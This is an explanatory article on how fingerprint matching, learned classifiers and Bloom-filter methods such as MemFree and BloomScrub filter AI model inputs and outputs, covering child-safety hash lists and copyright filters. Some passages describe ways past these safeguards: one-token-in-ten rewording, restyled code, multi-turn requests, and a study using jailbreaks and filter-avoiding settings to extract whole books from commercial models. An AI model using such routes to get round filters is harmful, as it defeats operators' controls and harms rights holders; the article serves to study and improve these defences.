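# Fingerprint matching and learned classifiers as safeguards on AI model inputs and outputs

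## Two ways to filter what goes into and comes out of a model

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, use filters to check what users send in and what the models send out. These filters are separate from the training that teaches a model to refuse some requests. Most use one of two techniques. Fingerprint matching reduces an item to a short code and looks up that code in a list made from known items. A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples that gives an item a score for a category such as violent imagery.

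A company can use matching to check whether an item is on its list of known items. A computer does this by comparing numbers, without interpreting what the item shows. A company can use a classifier to judge whether an item is the kind of thing it forbids, even if nobody has looked at that item before.

Both techniques are older than chatbots. *Separating fact from fiction* (2026), by Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the internet, points out that anti-virus programs recognise malicious files by their signatures. Image search engines also look up pictures by their codes, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Generative models make filtering harder, because the company must filter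 new material that its own product makes as well as what people upload.

The filters also protect only the service they belong to. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of controlling models in use and found that people can remove the controls inside a model by retraining it, while controls on the platform can persist. But the platform's filters don't apply when someone runs a downloaded model on a home computer.

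### Where the filters sit

When a user uploads a photograph for an image model to edit, the service can check it as it arrives. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI wrote that it checks all image uploads against the list kept by Take It Down, a service for children whose sexual images are circulating online, and exempts only customers who meet stringent requirements. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of such material, runs Take It Down. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a second check on uploads, a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn that looks for abuse images that aren't on any list.

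Next, a language model compares the written request with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it before the image model receives anything, according to the company's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Another model checks all the text and pictures that go into the generation, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to draw out forbidden images. With one version of the image model, 77.0% of the prompts produced a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that got past the filters. Everyday requests are far less hostile, so the last figure does not estimate how often ordinary users see such pictures. Video involves more checks. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card lists prompts, output frames and audio transcripts among the things its safety models examine.

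Chatbot text is hard to filter because it usually appears piece by piece. The service can hold back each piece until the filter has checked it, which makes the user wait. It can also show the text immediately and check it in parallel, as Microsoft proposed for an "asynchronous" filter in its Azure OpenAI service, but the user may then read the start of a forbidden passage before the filter stops the rest. Copied text is even harder to catch in time, because the first few words of a song are seldom enough to identify it.

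Some checks happen after the conversation is over. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, separates online from offline classifiers mainly by how much delay is acceptable. An offline check can use a slower model or a human reviewer, and it can cover a whole history of use. The history matters because a user can spread a harmful request over several turns that each look harmless alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore advises that filters take the earlier conversation into account.

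When a filter flags an item, the service can block it or rewrite an answer to remove the offending part. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, also includes human review and action against the account. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation offers approved customers a setting that labels text without blocking any of it. A more severe response is a report to the authorities. The AI video company Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its staff review all flagged content by hand and that it sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. A wrong report can do more harm than the annoyance of a wrongly blocked answer, because it can give an innocent person's details to the police.

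### Codes, scores and thresholds

A cryptographic hash is a code that changes completely when any bit of a file changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash should change little when someone alters an image, video or sound in ways a person would barely notice, such as saving a photograph at a smaller size. Ofcom gives a simplified example that divides a grey copy of a picture into a five-by-five grid and records each square as a one or a zero, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average, to produce a 25-digit hash.

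A service checks new items against a hash list, which is a collection of codes for confirmed items. For text, a service can build its list from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. For example, "The cat sat on the mat" contains four three-word n-grams, starting with "the cat sat". Two texts that share many long n-grams probably have a common source.

Cryptographic hashes either agree or differ. Perceptual hashes need a threshold, the distance at which the filter counts an item as a match. If h(s) is the code of a new item s, D the hash list, d a measure of the distance between two codes and ε the threshold, then s matches when

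d(h(s), h′) ≤ ε for at least one code h′ in D.

In the toy version, d can be the number of digits that differ. If ε is 3, a picture matches when its code differs from a listed one in two places, but not when it differs in four.

A classifier produces a score instead of a distance. The *CSAM Detection* documentation from Hive, a company that sells moderation software, describes a score between 0 and 1 for each class, with the scores adding up to 1. The operator again picks a threshold. A picture that scores 0.8 passes if the threshold is 0.9 but is blocked if it is 0.7. Other products do part of this work for the customer. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its free moderation model returns a yes-or-no flag for each category along with the score. Microsoft sorts content into severity levels and lets customers choose whether to block everything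 from "low" upwards or only "high" content.

Either kind of filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, such as a family's beach photograph that a classifier mislabels as abuse. A false negative is an item that the filter should flag but misses, such as a listed photograph cropped so heavily that its code falls outside the threshold. Evasion is deliberately changing an item so that the filter misses it while a person still sees the same content.

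Matching can also produce false positives, called collisions, in which two different items have the same code or codes close enough to count as a match. Ofcom reproduces two photographs that look nothing alike but share a perceptual hash, though nobody had tampered with either.

A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent items. No setting is correct in general, and Ofcom lets the choice depend on which error does more harm in a given use. Operators mostly want to know the precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the target category. Precision depends on both the threshold and the base rate, the share of all checked items that belong to that category. The same filter can therefore have high precision on a test set in which half the images are forbidden and low precision on ordinary traffic, where such images are rare.

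### What a list can contain

Matching needs a list, and whether one can exist varies with the content.

Copyrighted text can mostly be listed in advance, because it, like a song lyric that a chatbot recites, existed before the model did. Models memorise some of their training data, meaning that they retain text or images well enough to reproduce them. Microsoft sells a filter that blocks known lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web pages in a model's output, and another that checks generated code against public repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a similar filter. Such filters can match only the passages that somebody has listed, and no company has a list of everything ever written.

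Fingerprint lists can also cover copyrighted pictures and music. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis, includes copyrighted material among the established uses of perceptual hashes. But a list of pictures covers only those pictures, not what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. Even a list of every frame from a cartoon character's films would probably miss a generated picture of the character in a new pose, even if a court would call that picture a copy.

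The most developed hash lists cover child sexual abuse imagery. NCMEC and the IWF each keep one, and companies that could not lawfully hold the images can check uploads against the hashes. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025) describes hashes as unable to stop new or edited content. That is right about new content. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, an organisation that publishes free moderation software, notes that newly created material by definition matches no existing hash. The claim is too strong about edited content if the hash is perceptual, because Ofcom finds that perceptual hashes generally cope well with format changes, mild compression and small added logos.

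Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give output it was trained or configured to refuse, are the least suited to matching against a list. A company can record the ones it has seen, and *AI Security Leaderboard* considers filters useful against known attack patterns. But the same work warns that indirect phrasing often gets past filters that read only text. Lists work better for photographs, where the target is the picture itself, than for jailbreaks, where the target is an effect on the model that many different wordings can produce.

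Both human-made and AI-generated content can be known or new. A newly generated image is not on any list because nobody has seen it yet. Once someone has found and confirmed it, its code can be added to a list, and OpenAI tells developers that NCMEC already offers a list for AI-generated abuse material. A generated image can also match on its first appearance if the model has reproduced a listed picture from its training data, or if its code happens to match that of a different, listed picture. Similarly, a passage the model has memorised may have been on a list for years before the model outputs it.

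### The expected trade

People therefore often expect a list to be precise but miss new items, and a classifier to catch new items but sometimes make mistakes. These expectations are a reasonable starting point, but both need testing.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' own devices, notes that perceptual hashing and classifiers can both detect files the system has never seen. Perceptual hashing detects only new files that differ slightly from one on its list, whereas a classifier can recognise a completely new image of the type it was trained on. How large that slight difference can be has to be measured.

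A match shows only that an item resembles something on the list, and the list may contain mistakes. Ofcom points out that outsiders can hardly check for them because possessing the original images is a crime. Sexton says a match means that "we know the content is an image of a child being sexually abused", which is close to true for cryptographic hashes if the list is right. With perceptual hashes, collisions can also cause false matches.

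The limited evidence supports the expected ranking. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation methods for encrypted messaging, treats matching by cryptographic hash as exact for practical purposes. It gives about three in 100 million as the lowest known false positive rate for a perceptual hash. It reports that classifiers typically did worse than perceptual hashes, but says further work is needed to show whether this holds for the best classifiers. For abuse images, that work could hardly begin while the makers of classifiers published so little. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that relied on fewer than a handful of opaque products until OpenAI published detailed results for its own classifier in November 2026.

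The two techniques also overlap. Apple's NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, but it uses a neural network to turn a picture into a string of numbers, which a further step shortens into a code. Hive's classifier also turns a picture into a string of numbers before sorting it into a category. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes classification as placing new content in a category by comparing it with a bank of previously flagged content, which sounds much like matching.

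Other filters don't fit neatly into either category. Microsoft lets customers block text that matches a pattern, which can catch new sentences without a trained model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that uses reasoning to apply a developer's policy to content, for cases where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier.

The distinction is still useful when someone has to explain why an item was flagged. After a match, a reviewer can in principle compare the item with the listed original. A classifier gives a score, so the reviewer has to judge the item without an original to compare it with. In practice, a reviewer checking a match may be little better off, because many list operators cannot lawfully or cheaply keep the originals. Ofcom warns that without them it may be impossible to confirm that a match is real.

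## Blocking exact copies of text and code

To catch copied text or code, a filter compares the model's output with an index of known text.

The filter usually begins by normalising the output, which means removing differences that don't affect whether it is a copy. It may lowercase the text, drop punctuation and ignore extra spaces. It then splits the result into overlapping n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive units. In many filters the units are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so a 200-token answer contains 191 ten-token sequences.

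The filter looks up each n-gram in the index. If one matches, some products withhold the whole answer. Others make the model choose a different word or rewrite the passage, or they show the passage with a link to its source.

### Fitting a billion phrases into a small table

Training sets can run to terabytes. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) judged it infeasible to keep a full copy that a filter could search quickly. They instead used a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item may be in a set.

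The table is a row of m bits that all start at zero. To add an n-gram, a program runs it through k hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those k bits to one. To look up an n-gram, the program checks its k positions. If any of them holds a zero, nobody ever added that n-gram, so the table has no false negatives. If all hold ones, the n-gram is probably on the list, but other n-grams may have set the same bits by chance. With N n-grams in the table, the probability p of such a false positive is about

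p ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

The best choice of k leaves about half the bits set. An unlisted n-gram then finds a one at each position with probability ½, so p = (½)^k. This gives the size of the table and the number of hash functions:

m = −N ln p / (ln 2)² and k = (m/N) ln 2.

For a billion n-grams and an error rate of 1%, the table needs seven hash functions and about 9.6 bits per n-gram, or 1.2 GB in all, which is much less than the text itself would take.

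The error rate p applies to each lookup, so the chance of at least one false hit in q lookups is 1 − (1 − p)^q. At an error rate of 1%, a 200-token answer, which needs 191 lookups, has about an 85% chance of a false hit. At that rate, a filter that withheld every answer with a hit would block most answers that contain nothing copied. At an error rate of one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.02%, or one answer in 5,000. The table then takes about 3.6 GB, three times the memory needed for a 1% error rate.

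These figures hold only if the operator has estimated N correctly. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing training data, describes a table designed to hold 30 billion n-grams with an error rate of one in a thousand. It received far more n-grams than that, and 91% of its bits ended up set. With the ten hash functions that the formula gives for that target rate, an unlisted n-gram would produce a false hit about 39% of the time. An operator who keeps adding new books to a table of fixed size will eventually have the same problem.

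A Bloom filter also doesn't record where an n-gram came from. It can be used to block matches, but a product that cites the source needs a larger index that stores locations.

### MemFree: checking every token

Ippolito and colleagues used their table in MemFree, a method that runs while the model is generating text. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. MemFree joins a candidate token to the nine tokens before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram in the table. If the 10-gram is there, MemFree sets the candidate's probability to zero, so the model has to use a different token.

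MemFree changes single tokens in a copied passage and leaves the rest of the answer alone. A filter that waited for the finished answer and asked for another if it found a copy would be simpler, but it might get the same passage every time if the model had memorised that passage and gave it a very high probability.

Ippolito and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile is a public collection of about 800 GB of text, and a table of all its 10-grams would have taken 40.5 GB. They cut this to 1.6 GB by listing only 10-grams that appear at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. At a 1% error rate, 1.6 GB can hold about 1.3 billion n-grams, close to the example above.

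Without a filter, the largest model, with six billion parameters, continued more than 12,000 training passages word for word. With MemFree and this shortcut, it did so for four, all of which occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile. One processor core made 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes. These results cover only exact copies, and a slightly altered passage can still get through.

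Ten tokens was a compromise, because a shorter n-gram would catch more common phrases and a longer one would miss short copied passages. Even at ten, the filter stops a model from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" in full. Ippolito and colleagues estimated the harm to ordinary writing by checking the reference answers of standard benchmarks against their table.

| Benchmark | Answers with at least one hit | Share of 10-grams that hit |
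|---|---|---|
| arXiv (summaries of scientific papers) | 86.8% | 1.38% |
| BillSum (summaries of US bills) | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| XSum (short news summaries) | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (short answers to questions) | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| WebNLG (Russian descriptions of facts) | 99.6% | 42.9% |

Ippolito and colleagues attribute high rates, such as those for scientific and legal summaries, to documents that were probably in the Pile. This explanation fits the bills, where many hits were names of acts of Congress. For the scientific papers, the table's errors probably matter more. At its error rate of 1%, roughly seven in ten of those hits would be false, and a summary is long enough for even rare errors to produce at least one hit.

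The Russian result comes instead from GPT-Neo's English-based vocabulary, which splits a Russian word into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a word or two. A limit that suits English can therefore make a filter nearly unusable in another language.

These figures describe the worst case, because they count the answers that a model could not give in exactly the reference wording, while a hit blocks only one token rather than the whole answer. An operator can also reduce the hits by lowering the error rate, using longer n-grams, or leaving out sources that a model may freely quote.

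### Copilot and the choice between blocking and citing

GitHub studied copying by its coding assistant, Copilot, before it offered a filter. GitHub (2021) found no significant overlap with training code in most of Copilot's suggestions, but its automatic search turned up 473 cases for closer inspection. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company introduced a setting in June 2022 that blocks suggestions when 150 or more characters (a few lines of code) match public code, ignoring blank space.

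The current version of the filter compares a suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. According to the documentation, GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the filter can miss recent code, and a match may point to a file that its owner has since deleted. The search has to be fast because Copilot makes suggestions while people type. GitHub (2023) allowed 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files.

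GitHub puts matches at under 1% of suggestions overall. It almost never saw a match in existing programs with plenty of surrounding code, because the model adapts its suggestions to that code. Matches were much more common in empty or nearly empty files, so someone starting a new project faces a higher-than-average risk.

At first, users could only choose whether to block matching suggestions. Since 2023, GitHub has also let them see a matching suggestion with a list of the repositories that contain the code and their licences. This suits developers who are happy to use open-source code and want to follow its terms. The list doesn't always make clear whom to credit, since matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. For suggestions that appear as the developer types, GitHub looks for references only when the developer accepts one,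 and it doesn't check any that the developer has altered.

The choice also has legal consequences. GitHub had already promised to cover business customers against certain legal claims if they blocked matches. When citation became generally available, GitHub extended the promise to business customers who allow matches and comply with the cited licences.

Blocking is not available everywhere. Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, gained code referencing in February 2026. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) says that the agent does not support blocking. Even if a customer has chosen to block matches, the agent uses the matching code and highlights it in the session log. GitHub's current policy documentation also lists two places where Copilot supports only annotation. A log entry with a link helps only if somebody reads it before the code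 goes into a product, and people often use agents so that they don't have to watch each step.

### Microsoft's detectors

Microsoft sells a similar check to developers who build products on its Azure cloud service. GitHub announced that Azure customers could use its code-referencing interface through Microsoft's detector for protected code. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the detector's index is current only through April 6, 2023, so the detector won't find code added to GitHub later.

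The two companies' statements are hard to reconcile if both products search the same index. Either Azure uses an old copy of the index or the warning is out of date. A customer who trusts the warning must assume that the detector misses more than three and a half years of public code. The detector could still catch older code that a model memorised, but finding no match would be weak evidence that the output doesn't copy a recently published library.

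Microsoft's text filter has different limits for different kinds of work. It counts more than 11 words of a song's lyrics as a violation, but allows up to 200 characters of a news article. For recipes, it ignores ingredient lists and basic instructions, which have little or no copyright protection, and flags personal stories or creative descriptions of 40 characters or more. The "selected web content" it covers is currently one website, webmd.com. The filter is also meant to flag long passages that are "substantially similar" to a news article, not only exact copies.

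These limits are based on the idea that a short quotation takes up a larger part of a song than of an article, a difference that a single value of n can't account for.

### BloomScrub: rewriting copied passages

MemFree changes a copied passage one token at a time, and the result can read badly. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed BloomScrub, which lets the model finish its answer and then has a model rewrite the copied parts.

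BloomScrub stores every run of 25 characters from the protected works in a Bloom filter, after normalising spaces, punctuation and capitals. It then checks every 25-character run in the answer and joins consecutive hits. A sequence of j hits makes a quotation of 25 + j − 1 characters, so 26 hits in a row make a quotation of 50. Isolated false hits are harmless because a long quotation requires many consecutive hits. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that 26 particular lookups in a row would all be false hits is about 1 in 10^52. The filter cannot show whether all the pieces came from the same article, so BloomScrub can also flag a passage assembled from several sources, which Zhang and colleagues want it to do.

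If the longest quotation reaches the operator's chosen limit, the program instructs a language model to paraphrase the answer and reword that quotation completely. The program then checks the new version and repeats the process up to five times. If a long quotation remains, the system can abstain by replacing the answer with a short refusal.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on two collections of news articles until it had memorised some of them. NewsSpan contains 28,000 articles from the *New York Times*, and NewsQA contains 10,000 from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They gave the model the start of each article and compared its continuation with the actual text. The table gives the longest run of characters that any continuation shared with the original.

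| Method | NewsSpan | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 542 | 314 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |
| BloomScrub with abstention | 41 | 42 |

Instructing the model not to reproduce copyrighted text did not shorten the longest copied run, which stayed at 542 characters on NewsSpan and rose to 575 on NewsQA.

MemFree's 164 characters are surprising because it was set to block runs of six tokens, which are normally about 25 to 30 characters. This may be because a model can produce the same text with different tokens, so a list of token sequences can miss a passage that a list of character sequences would catch. The comparison may therefore favour BloomScrub partly because it matches characters instead of tokens.

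BloomScrub also preserved more of the model's knowledge than MemFree. Zhang and colleagues asked factual questions about the articles and scored the answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. On NewsSpan the score was 47.9% with no defence, 47.8% with BloomScrub and 45.0% with MemFree. But paraphrasing can introduce mistakes. In an example from the paper's appendix, the draft uses a "chemical nickname" for an Iraqi official convicted of genocide, and two rewrites change this to "the infamous chemical engineer".

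"Certified" in the title applies only when abstention is switched on. The system then guarantees that no answer contains a quotation from the listed works longer than the chosen limit. Bloom filters have no false negatives, so every 25-character piece of a listed work produces a hit. A long quotation therefore always appears as an unbroken sequence of hits, and the system either removes it or refuses to answer.

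The guarantee does not cover works that are not on the list, and it does not establish that an answer is lawful. It also limits the longest quotation rather than the total amount of copying. When Zhang and colleagues added up the shared passages in each answer, the highest total on NewsQA fell only from 117 words with no defence to 84 with BloomScrub, and abstention did not lower it further.

Guaranteeing that no answer exceeds the quotation limit also means refusing some answers. With a 50-character limit and no abstention, 10.9% of the NewsSpan answers and 5.6% of the NewsQA answers still contained a longer quotation, so a system with abstention would have to refuse at least roughly those shares. Some of the remaining quotations were long names, such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is over the limit by itself and can't be shortened by paraphrase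 without losing the name. Refusals should be much rarer with a 100-character limit, since at most 0.1% of answers contained a quotation that long after rewriting.

A chatbot that uses BloomScrub also has to hold back the whole answer until the check, and possibly several rewrites, are complete.

### Methods that do without a lookup

Some newer methods aim to prevent copying without searching an index. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three such methods on models they had trained to memorise five classic novels. With no defence, a Llama model reproduced an average of 26.3% of a passage word for word. Lowering the probability of words favoured by a second model, which had learned the same novels, reduced this only to about 20%. Training the model to refuse instead of copying reduced it to 0.2%, but 58% of the model's answers to ordinary factual questions then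 fell into repetitive loops.

The remaining method reduced copying to 2.9% by using a learned classifier that read the model's internal activity before the model began to write. In the tests used to choose its settings, the classifier caught 87% of the inputs it should have stopped, but also flagged 11.3% of harmless ones. A well-sized Bloom filter has a far lower false-positive rate, though it needs a lookup for every token, while the classifier runs once per prompt. All three methods needed the protected books for training, so they remove the search, but someone still has to know in advance what to protect.

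*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) also removed that need. It pairs a strong model, which may have memorised protected books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The method mixes the two models' predictions for each token, using the strong model as much as it can while keeping the total departure from the safe model within a set limit.

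He and colleagues also tested MemFree on much larger models than GPT-Neo. They measured how much of the gap in copying between the strong and the safe model each method closed:

(copying by the strong model − copying with the defence) / (copying by the strong model − copying by the safe model).

MemFree caused almost no slowdown on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it closed 75% of the gap in only one of six pairings of strong and safe models. Anchored decoding closed 75% in all six, and ran about 1.1 times slower than normal on the Llama model. The test was demanding for MemFree because the measures included near-verbatim copies. It also gave MemFree a list from a single retrieved passage for each prompt, instead of a table of the whole collection. The test therefore shows more about the limits of blocking exact n-grams than about how well a complete list would work.

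Anchored decoding comes with a mathematical guarantee, but a weaker one than BloomScrub's. If p is the distribution of the outputs that users receive and p_s that of the safe model, the guarantee is

D(p ‖ p_s) ≤ K,

where D measures how far one distribution departs from the other and K is the budget. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, asked what this rules out. A model that recites a passage x with certainty departs from the safe model by exactly −ln p_s(x), where p_s(x) is the probability that the safe model would write the passage by itself. If K is at least that large, the guarantee allows the recitation.

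The budget grows with the length of the answer. At a setting that He and colleagues used, it reaches 600 for a 200-token answer, but reproducing a typical protected stretch of 50 tokens takes only about 160. Vijayavallabh found that the budget was too large to rule out copying any of the 758 protected passages in the test, though this doesn't mean that the method copied them all. In experiments, copying began only when the budget per token came close to the amount per token needed to reproduce the passage. But when the budget was small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful, automated judges could not tell the output from that of the weaker safe model.

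Vijayavallabh's alternative is to let the safe model write n complete drafts and choose the best. Every output must be one of the drafts, so the probability of any given text is at most n times its probability in a single draft. With 64 drafts, a passage that the safe model would almost never write remains extremely unlikely, however long the answer is. In tests, this method reproduced no protected passage near-verbatim. It took about 22 times as much computation as anchored decoding when the server ran only the safe model. Its answers can also be no better than the safe model's best draft, and the largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks had seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

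## Copies that are not exact: reworded text, pictures and music

A filter that looks up exact runs of text, such as MemFree, stops a model from reproducing a passage word for word, but the model may still reproduce it with small changes. Ippolito and colleagues saw GPT-Neo do this without being prompted to. When MemFree blocked a token, the model often misspelt a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorised passage. Blocking the most likely token leaves the next most likely one, which in a memorised passage is often a slightly different way of writing the same thing. Because MemFree looks for runs of ten tokens, changing one token in every ten is enough to avoid a match.

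GitHub's Copilot had a similar weakness in 2022, when superficial restyling was enough to get memorised code past its filter. GitHub said at the time that the filter would catch "matches or near matches", but didn't explain how near. Its later descriptions give little detail on how much a suggestion can differ from public code and still match, so the 2022 result may not hold for the current filter.

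### Measuring how close a copy is

To catch near copies, a filter needs a measure of similarity and a threshold. Edit distance is the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text makes long and short passages comparable:

edit similarity = 1 − d(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|).

BLEU, a score that researchers developed to grade machine translation, compares runs of one, two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the new text's runs of each length that also occur in the original, then

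BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where b is 1 unless the new text is shorter than the original, in which case b lowers the score. A simpler measure is the longest common run, the longest sequence of consecutive words that appears in both texts.

All three compare wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text, after training that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. A program usually compares two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them,

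cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Embeddings can catch a complete paraphrase, but two reporters' independent accounts of the same football match will also score highly.

Suppose a protected story contains the sentence "The old lighthouse keeper counted the ships until the fog came in", and a model writes "boats" instead of "ships". Eleven of the copy's twelve words appear in the original, as do nine of its eleven two-word sequences, seven of its ten three-word sequences and five of its nine four-word sequences. The BLEU score is the fourth root of 11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9, or about 0.73. Four of the 65 characters differ, so the edit similarity is 1 − 4/65, or about 0.94.

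Two notices written independently might read "The museum is open from nine to five every day except Monday" and "The library is open from nine to five every day except Sunday".

| Pair | BLEU | Edit similarity | Longest common run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse sentence and its copy | 0.73 | 0.94 | 6 words |
| Museum and library notices | 0.73 | 0.85 | 9 words |

A filter with a BLEU threshold of 0.75 would miss the copied sentence. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would catch it but also flag the notices. The longest common run ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. Edit similarity ranks them correctly, but only when the rewording is light. If the model also writes "aged" for "old", "tallied" for "counted" and "the mist rolled in" for "the fog came in", the edit similarity falls to about 0.70, well below that of the notices.

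Longer passages are easier to judge, because ordinary phrases rarely stay the same for a whole paragraph. Ippolito and colleagues compared 50-token continuations and counted a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorisation. A pop lyric with a few words changed scored 0.79. By this measure, models running without a filter had memorised up to twice as many passages as they had when only exact copies were counted.

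MemFree reduced near copying as well as exact copying, especially of passages that occur many times in the training data. But its outputs still had an average BLEU score of around 0.6, regardless of model size. In 0.16% of cases the filter noticeably increased the similarity to the original, because the token it blocked would have made the output diverge from the original.

Ippolito and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold by reading examples. Every example they read above it looked like clear memorisation, but they warn that a person might not agree in every case and that a filter using the same rule could produce many false positives. Their experiment was also easier than filtering because it compared each output only with the passage the model was supposed to continue. A filter has to compare each output with every protected work, which gives innocent resemblances many more chances to occur.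 It also has to search for likely sources and then compare the output with each of them, because a single lookup in a Bloom filter can't find near copies.

Many near copies are harmless. Ippolito and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 the first 100 words of well-known documents. One version continued 23 of 42 open-source licences and nine of 77 novels almost word for word, and the other continued 30 of the licences and seven of the novels. Programmers are supposed to reproduce licences, so a filter that blocked every near copy would mostly get in their way.

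### Microsoft's text detector

Microsoft's detector allows 11 words of a song and 200 characters of a news article. It is also meant to catch longer news passages that are "substantially similar" to the original. A brief factual summary of an article is acceptable if it is clearly labelled as a summary and doesn't paraphrase a substantial part of the article. Even a short quotation from a song has to be relevant to the user's request, but lyrics in the public domain are exempt. The rules also forbid instructions for getting round a newspaper's paywall, even if the instructions copy nothing.

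To apply all these rules, some part of the system would have to judge what a passage means, which a list of n-grams or an edit distance can't do. Alternatively, the rules may describe what Microsoft wants the detector to do rather than what it reliably does. The documentation doesn't specify how the detector compares texts, how similar texts must be to count as "substantially similar", or how often the detector makes mistakes, so a customer can't tell from it whether the lighthouse sentence with "boats" would get through.

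Whether a text is a copy depends on its relation to another text. A trained classifier given only the lighthouse sentence can't identify it as a copy unless it has memorised the original story. A classifier could more plausibly learn to compare an output with a candidate source, but few error rates for such detectors have been published. The classifier in *CopyShield* never receives the finished answer, so its results don't measure how well a classifier would recognise a reworded passage.

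### Books from commercial models

Researchers usually study memorisation in open models, which come without a company's filters. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They supplied only a short passage from the opening of each book, so the rest had to come from the model.

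To measure the result, they found the blocks of words that matched the book exactly and joined blocks separated by no more than two words. They discarded blocks under 20 words, joined the rest across gaps of up to ten words, and then discarded any under 100 words. The recovered share is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks divided by the length of the book. This method discards a nine-word coincidence like the one in the opening-hours notices. A filter would need a lower minimum, because a 100-word minimum would miss even a complete chorus from most songs.

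The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Needed a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

These figures come from the best single runs, and the researchers adjusted the settings for each system separately, partly to avoid output filters. They therefore reject using the results to rank the four systems. Even the lowest figure represents about 3,200 words, most of a first chapter.

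Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*, while GPT-4.1 produced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count. Extraction failed at the first step on all four systems for two novels. One was a romance, *The Duchess War*, and the other, included as a check, was published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. The figures are probably higher than they would be for a typical book, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open Llama model was known to have memorised.

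The study can't establish which safeguard failed. A commercial system may combine a model trained to refuse, a filter on prompts and a filter on outputs, but a customer sees only the final response. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, which could reflect its training or a separate filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a link to documentation about reciting copyrighted material. That suggests an output filter, but doesn't show how the filter recognises a book.

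When the text got through, there may have been no output filter, the filter's list may not have included the book, or the filter may have checked each short response separately and found too little copied text in any of them. A near-verbatim passage of 9,070 words almost certainly contains many exact runs of ten tokens, so a filter with a complete list like MemFree's would have flagged it. The longest passages therefore point more to gaps in the filters' coverage than to a failure to recognise rewording.

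A low figure also does not prove that a safeguard worked. The model may not have memorised the book, or may have started writing its own version. A test that supplied more of each book's text recovered more from GPT-4.1, so the first test had missed some of what the model had memorised.

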